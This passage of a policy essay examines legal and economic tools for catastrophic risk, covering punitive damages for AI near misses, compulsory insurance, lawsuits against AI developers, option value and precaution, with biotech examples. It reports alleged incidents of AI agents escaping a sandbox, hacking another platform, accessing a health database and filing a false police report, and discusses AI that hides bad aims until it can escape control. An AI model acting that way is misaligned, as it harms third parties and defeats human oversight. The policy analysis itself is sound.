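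### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that nobody could compensate for. He therefore wants courts to charge for the risk in advance by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases that came close to disaster. The rest of his framework is strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

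Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a way that reveals the same fault but does only $1 million in damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages in the smaller case, the developer's expected penalty is 10 per cent of that, or $1 billion. This equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, so the developer has the right incentive to fix the fault even though nobody could collect the $10 trillion.

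The proposal depends on near misses happening. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, describes some possible near misses. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also alleges that one AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

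So AI systems sometimes fail in revealing ways before they cause a disaster, but it is less clear how close any of these incidents came to one. Breaking out of a test environment seems relevant to whether developers could lose control of a more capable system, while a false police report might only show poor judgement.

The most dangerous systems might also give no warning. In Noema magazine, Weil describes an AI system that reveals its bad aims in a minor incident, after which its developer can reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil concedes in an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if such incidents are unlikely. If the chance of a near miss in the example were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the punitive award would have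 to be $100 billion, and a developer worth $10 billion would again be judgment-proof.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Häfele doubted that experience could ever settle such estimates for reactors, and the problem is at least as hard here. If one expert witness puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, their figures for damages will differ by a factor of 100.

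Developers might respond by eliminating the near misses and leaving the larger danger in place, perhaps by training a system not to do anything that looks alarming. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger one. A precaution that prevents both would then save a developer much more in damages than one that prevents only the smaller harm. This is the right principle, but courts would have to estimate yet another quantity that nobody has measured.

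Finally, the threat works only if developers believe it. They would have to expect very large awards before any court had made one, and American constitutional law gives them reason for doubt. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In the example, the award is 10,000 times the compensation. A state legislature could make the threat more credible by passing a law that set out the formula in advance, but companies could still challenge the law.

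Weil's proposal therefore seems most useful for dangers that produce frequent small failures, which are also the ones developers can learn from by trial and error. It would add little for a system that hides its faults. Weil also acknowledges in the LawAI article that courts could not reasonably hold a leading developer liable for the recklessness of rivals trying to catch up.

### Compulsory insurance

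A government can instead require companies to insure against harm they could not pay for. If the developer in the first example had to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $1 billion. An insurer could waive the premium if the developer spent $500 million on removing the risk, and the developer would then choose to remove it. Requiring developers to own $100 billion before starting would also solve the problem, but it would shut out firms that could easily pay the premium.

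For insurance to encourage precautions, the insurer has to be able to check what the developer does. If it can't, the developer pays the same $1 billion with or without the precaution, and no longer has even its own $10 billion at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can easily confirm that a factory has fitted a valve, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a developer has made an AI model safe, partly because developers themselves don't fully understand how their models work.

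The nuclear industry has the longest experience with insurance of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another. But the law limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any costs above it.

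Japan put no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but this did not ensure that they could pay. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, had ¥120 billion of cover for the site. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the accident's total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. By then the state had taken control of TEPCO and was advancing the money for compensation. The public had been the insurer of last resort all along, but had not charged TEPCO a premium that matched the risk.

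### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The United States created an explicit government backstop for terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks, when many people thought the risk was uninsurable. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how it works. Certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims. If losses pass a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest. The Treasury is required to recover much or all of its money, through surcharges on later premiums, only if total insured losses stay below a legal limit, so taxpayers are most exposed in the largest disasters.

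Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors are most interested in the programme's annual exercise. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to calculate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

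Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. Insurers usually price risks from records of past losses, which don't exist for AI. Asking hundreds of insurers to estimate the cost of the same scenario would give officials and companies some figures to work with, and might reveal weaknesses to fix in advance. Carpenter and colleagues answer the objection that AI disasters could spread much further than any terrorist attack by saying that nobody can know which scenarios insurers can handle until insurers try some. They also point out that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in 2001 and is now a working market.

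This exercise seems cheap enough to be worth trying, but it estimates only how much damage a given disaster would do. A premium that rewards care must also reflect how likely the disaster is and how much a particular precaution would reduce that likelihood. Terrorism insurance is also a poor guide to deterrence because it spreads victims' losses without giving attackers any reason to stop, whereas liability cover for AI would have to influence the companies that create the risk.

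Most insurers, however, were retreating from AI risk in 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. AI developers also have trouble finding cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

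Several start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, now offer specialist AI insurance. An employee of that company describes the new market in another article for LawAI. These start-ups may learn to price ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers costly wrong advice. A developer without insurance may still be careful, because its own money is at risk. But it can still pay only what it has, and once that runs out, the remaining victims get nothing.

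### Asking a court to act first

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. To prevent harm, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

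The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering public health or interfering with people's use of their property. As evidence they cite the incidents of 2026 and the companies' own warnings, such as an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". The nonprofits say they have been harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

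An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company doesn't need money to obey an order to stop. But it is much closer to a ban than to ordinary liability, so Shavell's point about knowledge applies. A judge would have to decide, without a catastrophe to examine, how dangerous future models are and whether safeguards would be enough. The judge would also have to consider the losses from stopping, as American courts do when they weigh the harms on both sides of an environmental case. An order against five companies would not bind their competitors. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported two months earlier that lawyers were sceptical of suing to prevent an AI disaster.

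Some state governments have made narrower requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a motion Florida filed in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A judge could grant Florida's request without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, because Florida asks only for outside oversight. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause came before any court had ruled, though the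 lawsuit may not have caused it.

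## How much is it worth paying to keep a decision reversible?

If a court ordered an AI developer to pause until it had better safeguards, the delay would allow time to learn, but people would lose whatever good the new models could have done in the meantime. Economists judge whether such a delay is worthwhile by estimating its option value, which is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more.

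Two 1974 papers brought the idea into environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with irreversible development, like logging the redwood forest in Sunstein's example. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris, whose planners had to decide whether to destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then pick whatever looks best today. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. By using the average, they overlook what they could learn by waiting.

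The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting has this value only if people can learn something in the meantime.

### A worked example

Suppose a company could deploy a new technology now or later. Deploying now yields 10 units of benefit, counting gains and losses to everyone. Later, the technology has a 90 per cent chance of proving safe and yielding another 40, and a 10 per cent chance of proving harmful and doing damage worth 200, or 20 if people can stop it in time. The company could also start with a trial at one-tenth of full scale. The table adds up the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Every row except the first treats the harm as irreversible.

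| Choice | Assumption | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | People can stop the harm | 10 + 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 | 44 |
| Deploy now | The harm is irreversible | 10 + 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 | 26 |
| Wait | Waiting reveals the truth | 0.9 × 40 | 36 |
| Wait | Only use reveals the truth | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 | 16 |
| Small trial | Harm scales with use | 1 + 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 | 35 |
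| Small trial | Any use causes the whole loss | 1 + 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 | 17 |

If people can stop the harm, the company should deploy now. Deploying is worth 44 and waiting is worth at most 36, because by waiting the company would give up earnings of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2. Waiting would be better only if the chance of harm were above 50 per cent, so permissionless innovation works well for technologies like this.

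If the harm is irreversible, deploying now is still worth 26, so an official who only compared benefits with costs would approve it. But waiting is worth 36 if research will reveal in the meantime whether the harm would occur, because the company gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20. Waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

Below 5 per cent, the company should deploy at once, even though the harm would be permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". Arrow and Fisher never claimed that officials should forbid every irreversible project.

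Waiting is worth only 16 if nobody can learn the truth without using the technology, because the company loses its early earnings and then faces the same gamble. If research has an even chance of settling the question, waiting is worth 26, the same as deploying now. So anyone who proposes a delay should be able to explain how people will use it to learn more and how likely they are to succeed.

Fisher and Hanemann give examples of learning that requires development and learning that doesn't. An oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off the Californian coast until it drills some exploratory wells, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think that people can usually learn about environmental harms without development. The history of CFCs supports their view, since Molina and Rowland worked out the danger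 from chemistry, and nobody had to release more CFCs to test their theory. It is less clear that this holds for new products in general, because some side effects of drugs appear only after large numbers of people have taken them.

When people can learn only from use, a small trial may be the best choice. In the example it is worth 35, almost as much as waiting for certain knowledge and much more than full deployment. A trial at a share s of full scale is worth 36 − 10s, which falls to 31 at half scale, so the company should run the smallest trial that will reveal the truth. Fisher and Hanemann stress the importance of this minimum size. They criticise an earlier model by the economist Myrick Freeman for assuming that any development, however small, provides the information.

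The trial is worth only 17 if even a little use causes the whole loss, because it then carries the full risk for a tenth of the early earnings. That makes it worse than deploying at full scale. Releasing cane toads or a computer worm carries this kind of risk, since a few toads or copies of the worm can multiply into a large population. The company then has no safe way to experiment, and unless it can learn by other means, it has to choose between using the technology and giving it up. It should use the technology if the possible loss is 200 and give it up if the possible loss is more than 460.

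How much the company should pay for reversibility depends on its alternatives. A safeguard that lets people stop the harm raises the value of deploying from 26 to 44, so it is worth up to 18 to a company that would otherwise deploy at once. The safeguard is worth only 9 if the company could run an informative small trial instead, and only 8 if it could learn the truth by waiting.

Option value can also be miscounted. Learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 16 to 36, and Fisher and Hanemann call this gain of 20 "quasi-option value". But waiting gains only 10 over deploying now, which is worth 26. They argue that Freeman confused these two gains. The OECD also warns against adding option value to a project's other costs and benefits as a separate item. The 36 already includes it, so counting it again would be the mistake that Wildavsky accused cautious planners of making.

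The OECD found few estimates of how large option value is in practice. One study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered far less than questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa suggested a much bigger effect, though only 158 people took part. It put the value of the chance to learn more over the following year at more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for the cleanup.

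### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is should pay for an option to prevent it later. In the example, the company buys that option by waiting, at a cost of 10. The principle applies even if the harm isn't enormous, but it depends on regulators learning something before the option runs out.

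The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for precautions against the worst outcomes, whether or not anyone expects to learn more. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected cost. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is, which economists call uncertainty rather than risk.

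The first two reasons are about mistakes in applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A one in 1,000 chance of losing 20,000 has the same expected cost as a one in ten chance of losing 200, but people may ignore the first. A principle that reminds officials of this helps them apply cost-benefit analysis correctly rather than replacing it.

A deeper problem is that the probability of harm may be uncertain. If one expert puts the chance of irreversible harm at 2 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the company in the example should deploy at once by the first estimate and wait by the second. One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If waiting will reveal whether deployment would cause the harm, the worst outcome of waiting is zero and the worst outcome of deploying is a loss of 190, so the company should wait. But maximin ignores probabilities,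 and would give the same answer if everyone knew that the chance of harm was one in a million. It makes sense only when people can't narrow down the probability and the precaution is fairly cheap.

Sunstein has also proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle". According to a review in the magazine America, it would limit precautionary regulation to pollution that could be catastrophic, and cost-benefit analysis would help correct people's exaggerated fears of smaller risks. This principle is much narrower than the strong precautionary principle that Thierer attacks, and close to the exception he allows.

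### Does better science justify earlier precaution?

The company in the example can only deploy, wait or run a trial. Many real decisions are about how much of something to use or emit while its effects build up, as with greenhouse gases. The case for early caution is weaker in those decisions.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two economies that use the same possibly toxic substance and face the same risk. In one, scientists will learn more about the damage before people decide how much to use later. The prospect of learning more has two opposing effects on how much people should use today. They can use more now, because they will cut back later if the news is bad. But since their later use will depend on the news, they face a riskier future, and prudent people prepare for that by using less now.

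Gollier and colleagues show that people should use less now only if their prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike gambles, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save more. If v is the benefit people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″.

In one standard model, the prospect of better science is a reason to take more precautions today if people would gladly accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth. If they would refuse it, as many people surely would, the prospect is a reason to take fewer. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

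*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to early caution, finding that the prospect of learning justifies keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised. The result holds when greater flexibility makes information more valuable, but it still fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Gollier and Treich (2012) judge in *Option Value and Precaution* that option value alone gives precaution a weak economic basis, because other effects are also at work. Their *Precautionary principle* names three effects that may support precaution: irreversibility, the prudent response to a riskier future, and ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to keep out foreign competitors. Sunstein accuses European farmers of doing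 this when they invoke precaution against American rivals who grow genetically modified crops.

Money spent on precautions can be lost for good too, as Sunstein warned about pollution controls. The economist Charles Kolstad makes the same point in a 1996 paper quoted by Gollier and colleagues. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues more generally that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. A power company deciding whether to replace its boilers to meet a new emissions limit has the same reason to wait as a planner deciding whether to clear a forest.

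Suppose the safeguard in the example costs 12 and has no resale value. If the company must install it before deploying, the project is worth 32. If the company can wait for the first signs of harm, it will need the safeguard only one time in ten, so the expected cost falls to 1.2 and the project is worth 42.8. Option value therefore favours delaying the precaution. This works only if people can notice the harm and install the safeguard before the damage is done, which would have been impossible with the Slammer worm.

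Keeping regulation flexible can also discourage investment. Pindyck says that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, and that governments that want more of it should care about stability and credibility. A temporary rule is easier to correct than a permanent one, but companies that expect it to change may delay useful projects until it does.

### One hundred small chances of ruin

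These calculations each concern a single decision, whereas Taleb and colleagues' argument about ruin concerns a long series of decisions. By their formula, if each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the risk over 100 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To keep that total below 1 per cent, a regulator would have to reject any trial with a risk above about one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. That may be roughly true of 100 unrelated technologies, but it is less likely for 100 uses of the same technology, because they may all depend on one unknown fact. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a law of nature makes a certain experiment ruinous every time, and otherwise it is always harmless. If the first experiment goes well, so will the other 99, and the total risk from all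 100 stays at 1 per cent.

Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 2 per cent risk of ruin in each trial. The risk in the first trial is still 1 per cent, but the risk over 100 trials is 43 per cent. If all 100 went well, observers could lower their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous from 50 to about 12 per cent. Taleb and colleagues would reject this inference from a clean record. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from having survived, because nobody would be left to observe the other outcome.

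The 63 per cent figure also assumes that the risk stays the same in every trial. People usually get better at handling a technology, and even slow learning greatly reduces the total risk. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first trial, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the total risk over 100 trials would be about 5 per cent. But the risk can also grow as a technology becomes more powerful. If it rose steadily from 1 per cent to 2 per cent over the 100 trials, the total would be 78 per cent.

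Learning of this kind requires smaller failures that people can survive and study, and reactor operators had plenty of them. If the only possible failure is ruin, people have little to learn from, and it is more reasonable to assume a constant risk. The argument is therefore strongest against allowing many different gambles, each with an unfamiliar danger and no warning signs, and much weaker against repeated use of one technology that fails in small ways first.

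### Risks on every side

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it rules out every option, including doing nothing. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) gives the example of an asbestos ban, which would lead people to use substitutes that carry their own risks. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful ones from them. If regulators must avoid any step that might do serious harm, they can neither require the tests nor waive them.

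The cost of a rule can itself kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs, though researchers dispute the link. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, which at those rates would have caused about 29, 13 or four deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would push people towards private wells, which contained more arsenic. By a low estimate, the limit would have saved six lives a year, but by a high estimate, more than 100 people a year were dying under the old limit. An official following a strong precautionary principle would have no way to choose between these possibilities.

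Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* explains why so many people think the principle gives clear advice. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so they notice the harm a new product might do and overlook the harm it might prevent. They also tend to look at one problem at a time and ignore the side effects of solving it.

This objection to strong precaution is convincing, but it doesn't count against option value, because the worked example already includes what people lose by waiting. That loss may be far larger than 10 if the technology is a medicine that people need now. The objection is also a problem for the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle when both choices could end in catastrophe. A country that gives up nuclear power avoids the worst reactor accidents but may burn more fossil fuel and worsen climate change. A rule about worst cases isn't enough to settle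 that choice, so officials have to compare the two dangers, including how likely each one is.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected values cause another problem when the possible loss has no upper limit. Suppose someone warns that the technology in the example also has a one in a billion chance of doing damage worth 100 billion. That adds 100 to the expected cost, more than twice what the project could earn. If a critic replies that the chance is really one in a trillion, the person giving the warning can say that the damage would be 1,000 times greater. Anyone could block any project this way by imagining a large enough loss. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging".

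One reply is to demand some evidence that the danger is real. Sunstein notes that even supporters of strong precaution want a risk to be scientifically plausible before they regulate it, though they set the threshold very low. Molina and Rowland met a much higher standard because they described a chain of chemical reactions that other scientists could check. Nobody can check a bare assertion that a technology might destroy the world. Someone else can just as easily assert that the same technology might save the world, and without evidence there is no reason to give either claim more weight.

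Another reply is to ask what people would learn by waiting. Someone who warns of a one-in-a-billion danger can seldom name an observation that would settle whether it is real, so the delay would never end. But this test would also dismiss some serious warnings. The small remaining risk that Häfele saw in reactors would fail it, yet engineers had good reason to build in layers of protection.

The problem is much less serious at ordinary probabilities. The 10 per cent chance in the worked example and the 1 per cent chance in the ruin argument are not tiny. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year.

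## How do defenders of permissionless innovation treat catastrophic risks?

Thierer, the best-known defender of permissionless innovation, makes an exception for disasters. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he writes that a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require at least a light version of the precautionary principle. His examples are uranium and bazookas, which governments don't let people own freely. A table in the book adds high probability to these criteria and contrasts each one with its opposite.

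| Precaution might make sense if the harm is | Precaution generally doesn't make sense if the harm is |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Even then, Thierer wants officials to do a cost-benefit analysis before they regulate. They should ask whether a rule would work, what it would cost in the long run, whether it would create new dangers, and whether something milder than regulation might be enough. He expects that doing nothing will often be best. He objects less when families or companies take their own precautions, because they don't impose them on everyone else. He also finds caution easier to defend for human cloning and genetic enhancement, but for the separate reason that they could change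 what it means to be human.

### All of the criteria, or any of them?

Thierer doesn't make clear whether a harm has to meet every criterion to justify precaution. He first lists the criteria as if all were required, and wants to limit precaution to the most unambiguous worst cases. But a few pages later he refers to "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes". He also uses "or" in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), where he adds harms that directly threaten life and limb.

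If a harm has to meet only one of the five criteria, the exception is so broad that little of the rule is left. Officials could demand a licence for a new kitchen knife, for example, because it is almost certain to cut some of its users. If a harm has to meet all five, the exception covers very little, and perhaps not even Thierer's own examples of uranium and bazookas. Most uranium ends up as reactor fuel, so any particular shipment is unlikely to do harm. A bazooka can kill several people at once, but that is not a catastrophe for a whole society.

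It seems fairest to read the criteria as factors to weigh together. Even so, two of them can point the wrong way.

"Immediate" could mean that harm soon follows a technology's use. That reading would count against precaution for asbestos, even though slow harms like that are among the hardest to correct later. The word could also mean that the danger itself is close. This reading is easier to defend, because officials who regulate something nobody can build for twenty years may aim their rules badly. But waiting helps only if they decide before somebody builds it.

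The requirement that harm be "highly probable" conflicts with the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer relies on. In the earlier worked example, a company did better to wait when its product had a 10 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm, provided that research could show in the meantime whether the product was harmful. Few people would call a 10 per cent chance highly probable. By that kind of calculation, a large enough harm can justify precaution even when it is unlikely.

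Thierer has a good reason to ask how probable a disaster is, since otherwise any imagined disaster could justify a ban. He argues that people already overrate new dangers because frightening events are easy to remember and established companies exploit fear to protect older products. It might be better to ask for a mechanism that other scientists can check, as Molina and Rowland provided for CFCs, than to ask for a probability.

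### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. They discussed the danger at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

The harm they feared was physical, possibly catastrophic, and hard to reverse if the bacteria spread. But nobody could show that it was highly probable. According to Morone and Woodhouse, most scientists at first thought they should be careful until they knew how great the danger was. If Thierer's exception requires all five criteria, it would not have covered these experiments.

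The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, banned six classes of experiment, though it could make exceptions, and graded the others by how dangerous they might be. The riskiest permitted work required air locks and other physical barriers. For the more dangerous experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do little damage.

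Scientists then tested their fears. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, and the bacteria all died within days. Researchers also monitored 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the bacteria in their stools. The NIH funded a worst-case experiment to see whether scientists could deliberately make a dangerous organism. Only one of the 13 combinations they tried made mice ill, and it did so much less often than the unaltered virus would have.

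The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978, and by the spring of 1982 it prohibited no experiments. In the mid-1970s the burden of proof lay with the researchers, but by the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote, it had shifted to anyone who still thought the work unreasonably risky. Thierer would put the burden on critics from the start.

A defender of permissionless innovation could call this a false alarm, and the bans delayed some experiments for several years. But people knew the alarm was false only because scientists had tested for the danger, working behind barriers in case it was real.

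Critics suspected that scientists had united to avoid outside regulation, and noted that the NIH both funded and policed the research. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part. But the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet nuclear experts never stopped arguing about reactor safety. Morone and Woodhouse think biologists reached agreement mainly because they could test the risks directly, whereas much of the analysis of reactor safety concerned accidents that had never happened.

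### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses only one. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Some of the scientists had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

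Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to create it. But it also quotes the UN's scientific advisory board, which concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing and that more people may become able to attempt it.

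David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the warning about mirror organisms. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that they could evade immune systems is not strong, and that several common antibiotics should still work against them. He thinks they would probably be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

The feared harm from mirror bacteria is therefore physical, catastrophic and, because bacteria reproduce, probably irreversible. But it isn't imminent, and scientists disagree about how likely it is. If officials waited until it met all five of Thierer's criteria, they might act only when somebody was about to make a mirror bacterium, or already had. If the warning is right, even a small trial would be unsafe, since a few escaped bacteria could multiply.

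Cost-benefit analysis supports much earlier action, mainly because people would lose so little by giving up mirror bacteria. Slides from the National Academies summarise the scientists' view that the bacteria have limited potential benefits and that work on individual mirror molecules should continue. Those molecules aren't alive, and some could make longer-lasting drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on them, told BBC Science Focus that this debate is easier than most because the useful molecules are separate from the dangerous bacteria. Giving up mirror bacteria would therefore make sense even if Perrin is probably right.

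Scientists can also study the danger without creating it, so waiting keeps open the option to proceed later, with better information. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for research into how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work.

Deciding where research should stop is harder. Scientists disagree about whether to make some complex cell parts, which could simplify the manufacture of useful molecules but would also bring mirror bacteria closer. Oehm wants to stop well short of a living cell, because if a rule forbids only the last step, even a small breach could produce one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, would start with a global moratorium on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror cells. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the scientists who issued the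 2024 warning also called for a moratorium.

Any such agreement would have to be very broad. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that a mirror organism would endanger the whole world no matter who created it. The paper therefore recommends that the United States work with China, and warns that an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

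### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In an online exchange, Thierer recommended Wildavsky's books to Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, and quoted Wildavsky's argument that suppressing a risk in one place often just moves it to people who are less used to coping with it. Crawford largely agreed with learning by trial and error, but replied that people can't risk an error when the result could be catastrophic, and that worse risks need more analysis and planning in advance.

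Crawford's approach is close to Thierer's own exception. The main difference is that Crawford lets the amount of precaution rise with the severity of the risk, while Thierer also asks whether the harm is immediate and highly probable. Both approaches require people to recognise a ruinous technology before seeing its effects.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis in a 2019 paper. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that greatly benefit people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per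 cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

Bostrom imagines that nuclear explosions had turned out to be easy to make. If almost anyone could destroy a city, a government would have to stop every attempt. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone on Earth wears a device that records sound and video for an AI system to check. He claims that the hypothesis gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and global government, but not that this would be desirable overall. He also suggests slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

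Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, replies that faster and broader progress can make people safer because dangerous inventions usually have technological antidotes. For example, cheap, effective vaccines could protect people from a bioterrorist without anyone having to monitor every laboratory. If researchers explore many technologies at once, they are more likely to find the antidote before the danger or alongside it. Faster progress also shortens any period in which the danger exists without the antidote.

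Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 16. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in years 5 and 8, and the dangerous period would shrink from six years to three. That would help a great deal if the damage built up slowly, but it would make no difference if the technology could ruin the world within a year, because the antidote would still come too late. An antidote such as a vaccine also has to be manufactured and distributed, and faster research may not speed that up.

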